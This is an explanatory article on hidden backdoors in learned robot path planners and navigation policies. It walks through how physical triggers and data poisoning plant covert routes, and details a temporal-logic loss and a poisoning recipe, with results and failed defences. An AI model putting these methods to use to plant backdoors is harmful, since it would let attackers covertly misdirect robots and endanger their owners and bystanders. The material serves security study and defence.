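# Small physical triggers and hidden backdoors in learned robot navigation

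## What is a backdoor in a robot that has learned to navigate?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trained machine-learning model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. In a robot that uses such a model to navigate, the behaviour is a turn, a stop or a whole route that the robot's owner never intended. The trigger is an object, a mark or some other physical condition in the robot's surroundings. An attacker chooses the trigger and the behaviour in advance, then either corrupts the model's training data or supplies a model that already contains the backdoor.

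Suppose a company buys a delivery robot with ready-trained navigation software and tests it for some weeks on the pavements where it will work. The robot reaches every address and keeps clear of pedestrians, so the company puts it into service. One day somebody leaves a small marked object beside a junction. When the object comes into the camera's view, the robot leaves its route and heads towards a place that an attacker chose months earlier. Once the object is gone, the robot drives normally again. This case is invented, but researchers have built small versions of it. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot, drove safely to its goal when the floor was bare. When a printed patch lay on its route, it turned left, turned right, went straight on or stopped, depending on which behaviour the experimenters had planted.

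### What a navigating robot computes

A conventional navigation system works in stages. Software turns readings from sensors, such as cameras and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses), into a map of free space and obstacles. A path planner uses the map, the robot's current position and the goal to produce a path, which is a list of positions to pass through. A controller then converts the path into motor commands. For a long time engineers wrote all of this software by hand, but a learned model can replace one or more of the stages.

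A learned path planner uses a neural network to help find a path. Xiong and Jagannathan (2024), in *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations*, define the task as a function that takes a map M, a start s₀ and a goal g and returns a path τ = [s₀, s₁, …, s_T] that is as short as possible, stays in free space and ends at g. The planners they study replace one part of a classical algorithm with a network. In one kind, the algorithm builds a path by sampling positions, and the network generates the next position to try. In the other, the algorithm searches a grid, and the network scores the candidate positions to determine which are explored first. Both networks learn from demonstrations, which are maps paired with good paths.

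A navigation policy replaces the separate stages with a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into driving commands. It usually learns by reinforcement learning, in which the robot, or more often a simulated copy, tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. In vision-and-language navigation, the robot follows written or spoken directions, such as "go past the kitchen and stop at the second door", and a model that handles both text and camera images picks each move.

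A backdoor can be in any of these learned parts. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists backdoor attacks on perception, planning and action, and notes that errors in perception carry through to everything downstream. A planner with no backdoor will still choose a bad route if a backdoored vision model classifies a blocked passage as clear.

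### How researchers measure a backdoor

Poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model learns something its owner did not intend. It is the best-studied way to plant a backdoor, though an attacker who trains the model can also tamper with the training process.

Attack success rate, which Xiong and Jagannathan call the trigger rate, is the share of trials with the trigger present in which the planted behaviour occurs. It should be compared with how often a normally trained robot behaves the same way, because a robot that mostly drives straight ahead would have a high success rate for a "go straight" backdoor even if it had no backdoor. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), an early study of game-playing agents, made this comparison by counting how often a backdoored agent and a normally trained one took the attacker's chosen action.

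Clean performance is how well the backdoored robot does its normal task when no trigger is present. It may be measured by the share of goals reached, the length of the paths or the total reward, whereas for an image classifier it is accuracy.

False activation occurs when the planted behaviour appears without the trigger. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) measured something close to this in face recognition. Their trigger was a particular pair of glasses, and they measured how often a wrong trigger produced the attacker's result. They write that this rate should be 0% for an effective attack.

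Kiourti and colleagues put the attacker's aims into three conditions. Write R(π, E) for the total reward that a policy π can expect in an environment E. Let π* be an honestly trained policy, π′ the backdoored one, and E′ the same environment with the trigger in it. Then:

- |R(π*, E) − R(π′, E)| is very small, so without the trigger the two policies perform alike.
- R(π*, E) − R(π′, E′) is as large as possible, so with the trigger the backdoored policy does badly.
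- |R(π*, E) − R(π*, E′)| is very small, so the trigger hardly affects an honest policy.

The second condition measures damage, which suits an attacker who only wants the robot to fail. An attacker who wants to send the robot to a particular place cares more about attack success rate, because a robot can lose a lot of reward without going anywhere useful to the attacker.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

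*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who has an outside party train a network, then checks the result on validation data that the trainer has never had. The user accepts the network if its accuracy reaches a level fixed beforehand. An attacker therefore needs a high attack success rate and unchanged performance on clean inputs. A backdoor that harms clean performance gets the model rejected before anyone can use the trigger, and an unreliable trigger is of little use to the attacker even if the model is accepted.

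Their experiments with handwritten digits show that validation can miss a backdoor entirely. The backdoored networks' error on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without a backdoor, and in some cases slightly lower. When an image had a single bright pixel in one corner, the same networks gave the attacker's label more than 99.9% of the time. The validation images contained no such pixel, so validation did not test for this behavior.

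*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) compares several backdoor methods on a driving task called "Intersection", and one of them fails the purchase test. It had a higher attack success rate than the paper's own method, but the robot's score on the normal task dropped from 238.4 to 158.6. An owner who knew roughly what score to expect would see that something was wrong.

Testers can include triggers in a test only by guessing them. Ordinary test driving, even weeks of it, would not include a well-chosen trigger, because triggers are rare by definition. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies that a trigger must be uncommon in normal operation, since otherwise it would disturb the system's ordinary work and make users suspicious. A close guess is not much help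 either. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors that began work in 2020. Its evaluators built image models with triggers that worked only in one colour, in one position or on one class of object. They did this by including non-working triggers in the training data, so that the model learned to ignore them. A tester who tried the right shape in the wrong colour would see a normal result.

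### Adversarial patches, spoofing and intrusion

Other attacks can also make a robot go astray, and they call for different defences.

An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to fool an honestly trained model. The attacker studies the finished model, or a similar one, and searches for a pattern that exploits its weaknesses, which Gu and colleagues describe as bugs in non-malicious models. In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks the trigger first and the model then learns to react to it, which leaves much more freedom to pick something inconspicuous. Chen and colleagues note, for example, that an earlier adversarial attack on face recognition needed glasses frames specially made for each wearer, whereas their backdoor used commodity glasses that different people could wear. The third condition of Kiourti and colleagues also provides a test, at least in principle, because an honestly trained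 model will react to an adversarial patch aimed at it but should not react to a backdoor trigger.

The boundary between a backdoor and an ordinary training flaw is not perfectly sharp. Reese and colleagues found that models often learn false shortcuts from their data without an attacker, such as linking cows with grass, and that an attacker could exploit some of these "natural trojans" much as if they were planted triggers. So when a model reacts strangely to an object, its behaviour alone will not always show whether someone tampered with it or it was just badly trained.

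Sensor spoofing gives a robot wrong data by feeding a sensor false signals, such as a counterfeit satellite-positioning signal. In the backdoor cases described here, the patch is physically on the floor and the camera records it correctly, but the network responds to it wrongly. Comparing sensors may expose a spoofed reading, but it will not expose a backdoor if all the sensors are accurate.

A learned backdoor lies in the numerical weights of the robot's neural network. It needs no malicious code on the robot and no connection to it at the time of the attack. A conventional software backdoor, as Chen and colleagues explain, is malicious code that lets an attacker in, often with a secret password. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) likewise distinguishes backdoors that exploit the learning process from traditional breaches, which exploit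 software flaws. Vassilev and colleagues accordingly leave attacks on the host platform to conventional cybersecurity. An attacker could still use an ordinary intrusion to plant a learned backdoor, by breaking into the robot's computer once and replacing the model file with a backdoored copy. The attacker would not need access again.

A backdoor damages integrity, the security property that a system does what its owner intends and has not been altered to do otherwise. Security engineers traditionally group integrity with availability (the system works when people need it) and confidentiality (private information stays private). A delivery company loses confidentiality if its records of customers' homes leak, availability if jamming keeps its robots off the street, and integrity if a robot goes to an attacker's address while appearing to work as usual. Vassilev and colleagues use nearly the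 same division, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality. They define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system perform against its intended objectives and produce outputs that serve the attacker's objectives. They classify backdoor poisoning of predictive models as an integrity violation. For generative models, which include many language-guided agents, they also list it under privacy.

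Poisoning that attacks availability degrades the model as a whole, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that standard performance metrics usually reveal it. A backdoor is harder to notice because it barely changes those metrics.

### From image classifiers to robots

Vassilev and colleagues trace backdoor poisoning to two 2017 papers, both on image classifiers. Gu and colleagues built a traffic-sign detector that misclassified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the image included a small added sticker. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Chen and colleagues achieved an attack success rate above 90% with only about 50 poisoned samples in a dataset of about 600,000 face images, and the attacker needed no knowledge of the model or the other training data.

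Most later studies added triggers to images digitally. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, instead took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven everyday objects, such as sunglasses, a bandana and stickers. Six objects gave attack success rates above 90% on their main model. Earrings did much worse, because the edge of the face had little effect on the models' output. The attacker also had to control 15 to 25% of the training data, a far larger share than in Chen's study, though of a far smaller dataset.

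Kiourti and colleagues extended backdoors to reinforcement learning in 2019, using agents that played six Atari games. The trigger was a small grey square in the corner of the screen. For attacks with a chosen target action, poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough. TrojAI's evaluators applied the idea to a task closer to navigation. In their "LavaWorld", an agent that sees only a few squares ahead must find the one safe crossing in a line of lava and reach a goal on the far side. Whenever the trigger was present, they rewarded the agent for entering the lava instead.

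Xiong and Jagannathan put backdoors in learned path planners in 2024. Two papers from the first weeks of 2026, the TurtleBot3 study and *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, then demonstrated backdoored policies on physical robots. In the latter, a robot with a depth camera accelerated forward and almost never turned when the trigger was in its surroundings. The researchers believe this is the first time a reinforcement-learning backdoor has caused harmful behaviour in a real robot.

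### Why a path is harder to corrupt than a label

Backdoors in planners differ from backdoors in classifiers more than it may seem. A classifier outputs one label from a fixed list, and the attacker can attach the same wrong label to every poisoned image. A planner outputs a path, which is a sequence of positions, and whether it serves the attacker depends on where the robot is and when. One behaviour that Xiong and Jagannathan planted requires the robot to be inside a certain region at every step from the 7th to the 20th, so a path that enters at step 12 or leaves at step 15 fails.

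The attacker cannot use the same wrong path on every map. A line that leads into the target region on one map can run through a wall on another, which would stop the robot before it reached the region. Xiong and Jagannathan therefore add obstacle avoidance to each planted behaviour, so the backdoored planner must still plan competently while it does the wrong thing. The attacker must also steer the robot through a network that only partly controls the path, because the network proposes samples or scores positions and a classical algorithm then builds the path.

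Navigation policies lie somewhere in between. If the planted behaviour is one command, such as "turn left while the patch is in view", it is much like a label. But each wrong command changes what the camera sees next, and the patch may drop out of view before the robot has gone anywhere useful to the attacker. For this reason, Kiourti and colleagues also counted how many consecutive frames had to contain the trigger before their agents lost a life. Xiong and Jagannathan remark that the earlier reinforcement-learning attacks pursued only simple aims, such as driving towards obstacles or away from the goal. To send a robot to a particular place by a particular time, an attacker must first express both in a form that training can use.

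## How is a hidden route written into a learned path planner?

Xiong and Jagannathan, both at Purdue University, published a method for writing a hidden route into a learned path planner in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in June 2024. They write the hidden behaviour as a short formula that gives any path a score, which is positive if the path does what the attacker wants and negative if it does not. A neural network learns by changing its weights to raise or lower a number, so an attacker can use ordinary training methods to raise this score.

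### The two planners

The sampling planner builds on RRT (rapidly-exploring random tree), a classical algorithm that grows a tree of reachable positions by trying random points until a branch comes close to the goal. Many of those points fall in useless parts of the map. *Motion Planning Networks* (Qureshi, Simeonov and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to propose better ones, and Xiong and Jagannathan attack a planner of this type. That planner's network receives the map, the positions chosen so far and the goal, and returns the mean and variance of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The planner draws the next position from that distribution and requires it to be in free space. When a position is close enough to the goal, or the planner reaches its sample limit, RRT builds the path.

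People use learned path planners because they are fast. In simple two-dimensional worlds with unfamiliar obstacles, Qureshi and colleagues' network took 0.11 seconds on average to plan a path, while BIT*, a leading conventional planner, took 2.63 seconds. Their system also checks each finished path for collisions, and one version uses a conventional planner for difficult stretches.

The search planner uses A*, a classical algorithm that explores a grid cell by cell. At each step, A* picks the candidate cell v with the lowest g(v) + h(v), where g(v) is the cost of getting from the start to v and h(v) is the estimated cost of getting from v to the goal. Conventional planners often use the straight-line distance for h. In the planner that Xiong and Jagannathan describe, a network computes h from the map, the cell and the goal.

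They base this planner on Neural A*, from _Path Planning using Neural A* Search_ by Yonetani, Taniai and colleagues (2020). In Neural A*, the network instead gives every cell on the map a number called a guidance cost, and h remains a simple distance formula. In both versions, lower numbers from the network make A* explore a part of the map sooner. An attacker who can change those numbers can therefore steer the search without changing the A* algorithm.

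Neural A* is also useful to an attacker because its network learns from the results of whole searches. Training signals cannot normally pass back through a search to the network, because picking the single best cell is an all-or-nothing choice. Yonetani and colleagues replaced that choice with an approximation that the signals can pass through. An attacker can therefore train the network towards a bad path in the same way that it is normally trained towards a good one.

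If the map marks obstacles explicitly, Neural A* always finds a path when one exists. It does not guarantee which path, so a backdoored version could still return a valid route through a region the attacker chose.

### Drawing the trigger on the map

In two dimensions, the planner receives the map M as an image with pixel values from 0 to 255. Xiong and Jagannathan describe the trigger with two further arrays of the same size. The pattern Δ contains the trigger's pixel values. The mask m is 0 wherever the trigger goes and 1 everywhere else. The map with the trigger on it is then

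M′ = m ⊙ M + (1 − m) ⊙ Δ

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Suppose a map pixel has the value 40 and the pattern has 255 at the same place. Outside the trigger m is 1, so the result is 1 × 40 + 0 × 255 = 40, and the map is unchanged. Inside the trigger m is 0, so the result is 0 × 40 + 1 × 255 = 255, and the trigger has replaced whatever was there.

The attacker wants φ(f(M′, s₀, g)) > 0 for every map M′ that contains the trigger, where f is the planner and φ is the attacker's score. The planted behaviour should appear however the walls, the start s₀ and the goal g vary.

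The pattern and the mask are fixed. In the drone-image experiments, for example, the trigger is a white square at the bottom right of the picture. The network therefore gets the same pixels in the same place each time, which is probably much easier to learn than an object that a moving robot sees from different angles and distances.

### A language for hidden behaviours

Each formula refers to at least one region of the map. Xiong and Jagannathan describe a region by its signed distance, a function P(s) that gives the distance from a position s to the region's edge, with a minus sign if s is inside. For a circular region with a radius of 2 metres, P is −2 at the centre, 0 on the edge and 3 at a point 3 metres outside. (Some mathematicians use the opposite signs.)

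Signed distance is more useful for training than a test of whether a position is inside the region. Paths that miss the region by 3 metres and by 10 centimetres both fail that test, but signed distance shows that the second is closer to success. Training can then reduce the distance gradually until the path enters the region.

The language has three basic operators. Each takes a first step t₁, a last step t₂ and a region P:

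- reach⟨t₁, t₂, P⟩ means that the path is inside the region at one or more steps from t₁ to t₂.
- avoid⟨t₁, t₂, P⟩ means that the path is outside the region at every one of those steps.
- stay⟨t₁, t₂, P⟩ means that the path is inside the region at every one of those steps.

The attacker can join these with "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). If T is the last step of the path, then reach⟨0, T, P₁⟩ ∧ avoid⟨0, T, P₂⟩ describes a path that visits one region at some point and never enters another.

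The steps are positions in a plan, so they do not correspond directly to seconds. The time a robot takes to reach step 7 depends on how far apart the planned positions are and how fast the controller drives the robot. An attacker who wanted the robot somewhere at a specific time would need to know both, as well as when the journey began.

The language is a reduced form of signal temporal logic, which engineers use to specify what a system must do and when. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025), a paper on quickly computing scores for such formulas, sets out the standard form, which also has "not" and "until". Xiong and Jagannathan had already used the reduced language for legitimate tasks in *Co-learning Planning and Control Policies Constrained by Differentiable Logic Specifications* (Xiong, Lawson and colleagues, 2023). That paper trained planners to visit several places in order,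 to go round them in a loop, or to choose between two pairs of places, and tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot and a real TurtleBot3. The task with two pairs of places has essentially the same formula as one of the later backdoors, and both methods include a weighted score for the formula in the training objective. The backdoor method is thus close to an existing method for making robots follow instructions, except that the robot's owner does not know about the instruction.

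### Turning a path into a score

Each operator has a score that is positive when the path satisfies it. With the maximum and minimum taken over the steps from t₁ to t₂, the scores are:

- stay = −max P(sₜ)
- avoid = min P(sₜ)
- reach = −min P(sₜ)

For stay, the maximum of P comes from the step at which the path is furthest out. If that maximum is negative, the whole path is inside the region, and the minus sign makes the score positive. For avoid, the minimum comes from the step closest to the region or deepest inside it, so a positive minimum means the path never entered. For reach, a negative minimum means the path entered at least once, and the minus sign again makes the score positive.

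In the preprint, Xiong and Jagannathan give a different formula for reach, max P(sₜ). This score would be positive for a path that never went near the region and negative for one that never left it, which contradicts their statement that every score is positive if and only if the path satisfies the operator. The standard rules, as Kapoor and colleagues give them, take the maximum over time for "at some step" and the minimum for "at every step". Since −P is the score for being inside a region, the score for "inside at some step" is max(−P), which equals −min P. The mistake is probably in the printed formula and not in the experiments, because training with that formula would push paths out of the target region, whereas the reported backdoors send them into it.

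For two formulas joined by "and", the score is the lower of the two, since both must hold. For "or" it is the higher.

Xiong and Jagannathan join obstacle avoidance to every planted behaviour with a logical "and". If φ is the behaviour and P_obs is the signed distance to the obstacles on a map, the full formula is φ ∧ avoid⟨0, T, P_obs⟩. Suppose a path scores 0.5 for staying in the chosen region but goes 0.3 deep into a wall. Its combined score is the lower of 0.5 and −0.3, which is −0.3, so it fails. If its closest distance to any obstacle is 0.2, it scores 0.2 and succeeds. A safety check that tests only for collisions would accept the attacker's path, because training has favoured paths that pass such a check.

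### A worked example

Suppose P is −0.5, −1 and −0.5 at three successive steps, so the path is inside the region at all three. The largest value is −0.5, so stay is 0.5. The smallest is −1, so reach is 1 and avoid is −1.

An exact maximum is awkward to train with because it usually depends on one step. A small change anywhere else on the path leaves the score the same, so training gets no information about how to improve those other positions. Xiong and Jagannathan therefore use smooth approximations, which with the signs corrected are:

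max P(sₜ) ≈ (1/ε) log Σ exp(εP(sₜ))

min P(sₜ) ≈ −(1/ε) log Σ exp(−εP(sₜ))

The sums run over the steps from t₁ to t₂, and ε is a positive number. A smaller ε makes the approximation smoother but less accurate. The paper uses ε = 5.

In the example, the sum for the maximum is e^(−2.5) + e^(−5) + e^(−2.5), or about 0.171. Its logarithm is about −1.77, and dividing by 5 gives −0.35. The smoothed score for stay is therefore about 0.35, compared with the exact 0.5, but every step now affects it. For small changes, the first and last steps each have about 48% of the total influence, and the middle step, where the path is already well inside, has about 4%.

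The preprint also omits the minus sign at the front of the smoothed minimum. In the example, where the true minimum is −1, the approximation is +1.03 without the sign and −1.03 with it. The corrected formula matches the rule in Kapoor and colleagues that the smooth minimum of a set of numbers is minus the smooth maximum of their negatives.

*A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) gives a bound of log(m)/ε on how far the smoothed minimum of m numbers can fall below the true minimum. Stay is the minimum of −P, so its smoothed score over three steps can be at most 0.22 too low, and the gap of 0.15 in the example is within that limit. For the 14 steps from step 7 to step 20, the limit is 0.53.

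For stay and avoid, this error makes training stricter than necessary, so a path with a positive smoothed score does satisfy the formula. For reach, the error makes training too lenient. A path that remains 0.1 outside the region at three steps has an exact reach score of −0.1 but a smoothed score of about +0.12, so a near miss can count as a success during training. The 2020 paper avoids this problem by using a different approximation for the maximum.

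### Two ways to plant the behaviour

The more direct method changes the training loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce. Normally, the planner's loss measures how far its path is from a demonstrated path τ on the same map. Xiong and Jagannathan add a term for the backdoor:

L_backdoor = L_benign(M, τ) − λφ(f(M′, s₀, g))

L_benign is the normal loss, s₀ and g are the start and end of the demonstrated path, and λ is the positive weight on the backdoor term. The planner trains on each map both with and without the trigger. It learns to copy the demonstration when the trigger is absent, and the formula is used to score the path it produces when the trigger is present. The loss includes this score with a minus sign, so reducing the loss raises the score.

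Training finds a suitable bad path for each map, so the attacker does not have to supply any. The method also avoids a problem that Xiong and Jagannathan see in earlier backdoors for reinforcement learning. Those attacks altered the reward, and the learner had to estimate from many trials which changes would increase it. Here the score is a smooth function of the path, so training can calculate which changes will improve it. But the attacker must control both the loss and the training maps. Xiong and Jagannathan consider a supply-chain attack, in which the owner gets the planner from an outside company that is malicious or compromised.

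The other method is data poisoning, for an attacker who cannot change the loss but has some leaked training data and can add to the training set. The attacker takes leaked maps, computes a path on each that satisfies the formula, and draws the trigger on the map. The owner then trains the planner as usual on both genuine and poisoned examples. The network learns to imitate the poisoned paths when the trigger is present and the genuine ones otherwise.

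Poisoning 5% of the training data was enough for high trigger rates. On the synthetic training set, which has 95 million pairs of maps and paths, 5% would be 4.75 million pairs. A computer can generate that many, but adding them to someone else's data unnoticed could be difficult. The share is much larger than the 0.025% of training states that was enough to plant a backdoor in Atari-playing agents. Xiong and Jagannathan report results only for 5%, so it is unclear whether a smaller share would also work on a planner.

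Neither method rewards the planner for reaching the owner's goal when the trigger is present. The backdoor term measures only the planted behaviour, and the poisoned paths are computed from the formula and a starting position. A robot that takes the attacker's detour may therefore never reach that goal, and the owner could notice this afterwards even if the clean tests had shown nothing wrong.

### The four planted behaviours

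Xiong and Jagannathan wrote four behaviours in this language and tested all of them.

| Behaviour | Formula, before adding obstacle avoidance | What the path does |
|---|---|---|
| Trap | stay⟨t₁, t₂, P⟩ | Remains in one region for the whole period |
| Misguide | reach⟨t₁, t₂, P⟩ | Enters one region at some point in the period |
| Branch | (reach⟨t₁, t₂, P₁⟩ ∧ reach⟨t₁, t₂, P₂⟩) ∨ (reach⟨t₁, t₂, P₃⟩ ∧ reach⟨t₁, t₂, P₄⟩) | Visits both regions in one pair, or both in the other |
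| Waste Energy | reach⟨0, t, P₁⟩ ∧ reach⟨t, 2t, P₂⟩ ∧ reach⟨2t, 3t, P₁⟩ ∧ reach⟨3t, 4t, P₂⟩ | Goes back and forth between two distant regions |

Misguide requires only one step inside its region, whereas Trap requires every step to be inside. The paper's abstract describes guiding a delivery robot to a specific wrong destination, but a robot that drives through the region and keeps going also satisfies the Misguide formula. To make the robot end its journey there, the attacker would have to combine Misguide with something like Trap.

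Branch accepts either of two outcomes, which could be useful on a map where obstacles make one pair of regions hard to reach. The language has no operator for "first here, then there", but Waste Energy gets the same effect with four consecutive time windows.

### How well it worked

For the main experiments, Xiong and Jagannathan generated 10,000 synthetic maps and computed 10,000 paths on each with a conventional planner. They trained the planners on 19 of every 20 maps and tested them on the rest, about 500. Testing on new maps matters because a planner could have memorised a bad path for each training map. To test the sampling planner, they also made a three-dimensional dataset of the same size, with point clouds instead of images.

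Their real-world data came from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which contains overhead video of eight locations and records the positions of people and other moving objects. They used the recorded tracks as demonstrations. The dataset does not label obstacles, so Xiong and Jagannathan counted ground as free if a track had crossed it. They used the same ratio of training to test data, but they do not report whether they reserved any of the eight locations for testing, so some of the "unseen" maps may show locations that were also used in training. For ordinary planning, Yonetani and colleagues had found that Neural A*'s average error in predicting pedestrians' paths was 16.1 at familiar locations and 37.4 at new ones.

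The table gives averages over the four behaviours. Extra path length and extra exploration are the backdoored planner's increases over a clean planner on maps without the trigger. Exploration is the number of steps the planner takes while looking for a path.

| Planner and data | How the backdoor got in | Trigger rate | Extra path length | Extra exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, synthetic | Training loss | 98.73% | 0.77% | 2.63% |
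| Sampling, synthetic | Poisoning | 98.01% | 2.95% | 3.82% |
| Sampling, drone images | Training loss | 96.55% | 2.31% | 4.13% |
| Sampling, drone images | Poisoning | 95.69% | 2.75% | 4.62% |
| Sampling, 3D | Training loss | 95.55% | 2.99% | 4.03% |
| Sampling, 3D | Poisoning | 94.59% | 3.23% | 2.12% |
| Search, synthetic | Training loss | 96.16% | 0.53% | 2.35% |
| Search, synthetic | Poisoning | 96.06% | 0.54% | 2.81% |
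| Search, drone images | Training loss | 97.05% | 2.72% | 6.86% |
| Search, drone images | Poisoning | 94.44% | 2.75% | 6.12% |

The lowest trigger rate was 94.44%, so the planted behaviour failed in at most about one in 18 triggered trials. Changing the loss worked better than poisoning in all five comparisons, but never by more than 2.6 percentage points, so an attacker who can only add data does almost as well as one who controls the whole training process. The four behaviours had similar trigger rates, with a standard deviation of at most 1.84 points in any row, which is somewhat surprising because Trap is much stricter than Misguide.

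The effect on clean performance was small. Xiong and Jagannathan write that paths became less than 2.99% longer in all settings, but their table shows 3.23% for the poisoned three-dimensional planner. The largest rise in exploration, 6.86%, is about four extra steps on an average of 59. An owner would need a clean planner with the same design and training data to notice such differences, and someone who buys ready-trained software is unlikely to have one.

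The paper does not report what share of goals the backdoored planners reached on clean maps or how often the backdoor activated falsely. The small change in average path length suggests that false activations were uncommon but does not rule them out. If the planted behaviour appeared in 2% of clean trials and made those paths 50% longer, the average would rise by only 1%, well within the reported range.

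The paper also does not report how often a clean planner satisfied the attacker's formula by chance, so the trigger rate has no baseline. This gap is more serious for Misguide, which needs only one step in the right place, than for Trap and Waste Energy, where accidental success seems very unlikely.

*When the World Lies* (2026) attacks planners that rely on a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. It tests them on four simulated tasks, including navigation between two rooms. As a control, the researchers showed the same trigger to clean models, which let them separate the attacker's intended action from the general confusion that a strange input can cause. In three of the four tasks, including navigation, the backdoored planner's actions closely matched the attacker's chosen direction on every axis, with average scores above 0.91.

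Xiong and Jagannathan also tested square, circular and triangular triggers, using the search planner, the drone images and the Misguide behaviour. Trigger rates ranged from 96.93% to 98.51%, and no shape was clearly better than the others. They conclude that a defender could not find the trigger just by checking a short list of likely patterns.

This test's results are listed separately for each shape and each method of planting the backdoor, which suggests that every planner learned the shape it was tested with. If so, the test shows that an attacker can choose the shape in advance, but not that a planner with a square trigger would also react to a circle, which would make false activation more likely.

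The paper also tested two defences. Further training on clean data left most of the planted behaviour in place, and trigger inversion worked only when the defender already knew what the planted behaviour was.

### From the map to the ground

In these experiments, Xiong and Jagannathan draw the trigger directly onto the map. On a working robot, sensors and mapping software would have to turn a physical object into the right pixel values in the right part of the map. A shadow, a poor viewing angle or a filter that removes small specks could spoil the pattern.

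The object might also have to be larger than "tiny" suggests. A synthetic map covers 10 by 10 metres with 64 by 64 pixels, so each pixel is about 16 centimetres wide. The text does not give the trigger's size in pixels, but a trigger three pixels wide would be about 47 centimetres across, roughly the width of a medium-sized cardboard box. People might well ignore a box that size on a pavement, but they would be able to see it.

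In the drone images, a pixel has no fixed size on the ground. Xiong and Jagannathan made their maps with scripts from Yonetani and colleagues, whose method cuts out the area around each pedestrian's track, adds a margin and resizes it to 64 by 64 pixels. A longer walk produces a larger area, so each pixel covers more ground. The bottom right corner also falls on a different place in each map. An object left at one spot would therefore appear in different positions and sizes on different maps, but the trigger in the experiments always has the same position and size.

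Xiong and Jagannathan also simulated the robot. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, a controller drove it along paths from planners trained on the synthetic data. The trigger rates, however, count planned paths, not completed drives. A real robot can slip, drift from its path or replan when a pedestrian steps in front of it, and any of these could easily disrupt a Trap that depends on 14 consecutive steps. The method also handles only positions in physical space. They leave planning with joint angles, as for a robot arm, to future work.

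Xiong has since worked on a different kind of trigger with Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025). In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, they write that pixel-level triggers are impractical in the real world. Their attack on self-driving systems uses the movements of one or more nearby vehicles as the trigger, and they generate those movements with the help of temporal logic.

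## Why is so slight a change to the scene enough?

A trigger can be small because its effect comes from training. In Xiong and Jagannathan's drone images, the white square blocks no route and covers little of the map. The path changes because training paired that square with a different kind of path on many maps. Similarly, a small red traffic light stops a lorry because drivers have learned what it means.

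The trigger only has to change the network's input enough for the network to learn to distinguish maps with the trigger from maps without it. Beyond that, the attacker can largely choose its size and appearance, which fits Xiong and Jagannathan's finding that squares, circles and triangles worked about equally well.

### Why adversarial patches are harder to make small

An adversarial patch has no such help from training, so it must work through its pattern alone. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes a pattern so salient to an image classifier that the classifier ignores the other objects in the picture. Against a robot, the pattern must also keep working as the distance and angle change. The survey *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025) reports that changing viewpoints and complex surroundings limited early attacks on navigating agents.

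*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (2024) tried to solve this problem by optimising each patch over many views. In one test, the researchers designed a patch using 20 views of a television monitor and tested it on 100 new ones. The vision model failed to detect the monitor in 89% of the new views, and in 98% when the researchers also tuned the patch's opacity. But the patches reduced the agents' success at reaching their targets by only 22% on average. The detection and navigation results come from different tests, but the gap suggests that an agent can often complete its task even when a patch disrupts detection in most of its views.

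In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026), an adversarial patch used against a corridor-driving robot fills a quarter of the navigation policy's input image. By contrast, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) planted backdoors with a trigger that covers less than 0.8% of the image. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, since one attack steers a robot and the other changes a model's text.

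*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives a theoretical version of the same contrast. For an input of d numbers, a naturally occurring adversarial example needs a change of about √d, while a backdoor planted by a malicious trainer needs only about d^ε, for some small positive ε. A map of 64 by 64 pixels has d = 4,096, so √d is 64, while d^ε is about 2.3 if ε is 0.1. Actual sizes also depend on constants that these expressions leave out. The construction is cryptographic, and only someone with a secret key can work out the right change for each input, so it does not model a sticker that anybody could put on a wall.

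### Spare capacity

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) explains how a model can learn a planted rule without performing worse on clean data. In a small version of its main example, a classifier computes x₁ + w·x₂ and answers "yes" if the total is positive. In all the clean data x₂ is 0, so the right answer depends only on x₁, and w can take any value without causing a mistake.

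An attacker can exploit that freedom. Suppose x₁ lies between −5 and 5, and the trigger sets x₂ to 0.1. If poisoned examples raise w to 100, the trigger adds 10 to the total and the answer is "yes" whatever x₁ is. A change of 0.1 overrides an input up to 50 times as large, and accuracy on ordinary data is still perfect. A white square in the corner of a map probably works in a similar way, because few ordinary maps contain one.

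Manoj and Blum call the general quantity memorisation capacity. Roughly, it is the number of separate groups of unusual inputs to which a type of model can give any answers the attacker likes while staying correct on ordinary data. Within their framework they prove that:

- if the capacity is zero for the triggers an attacker can use, no backdoor is possible;
- if it is at least one, some trigger will work, given enough poisoned examples;
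- if it is k, the attacker can plant k backdoors with k different triggers.

Researchers have also proved that a random pattern will very probably work as a trigger if ordinary data occupy only a small fraction of the input's dimensions.

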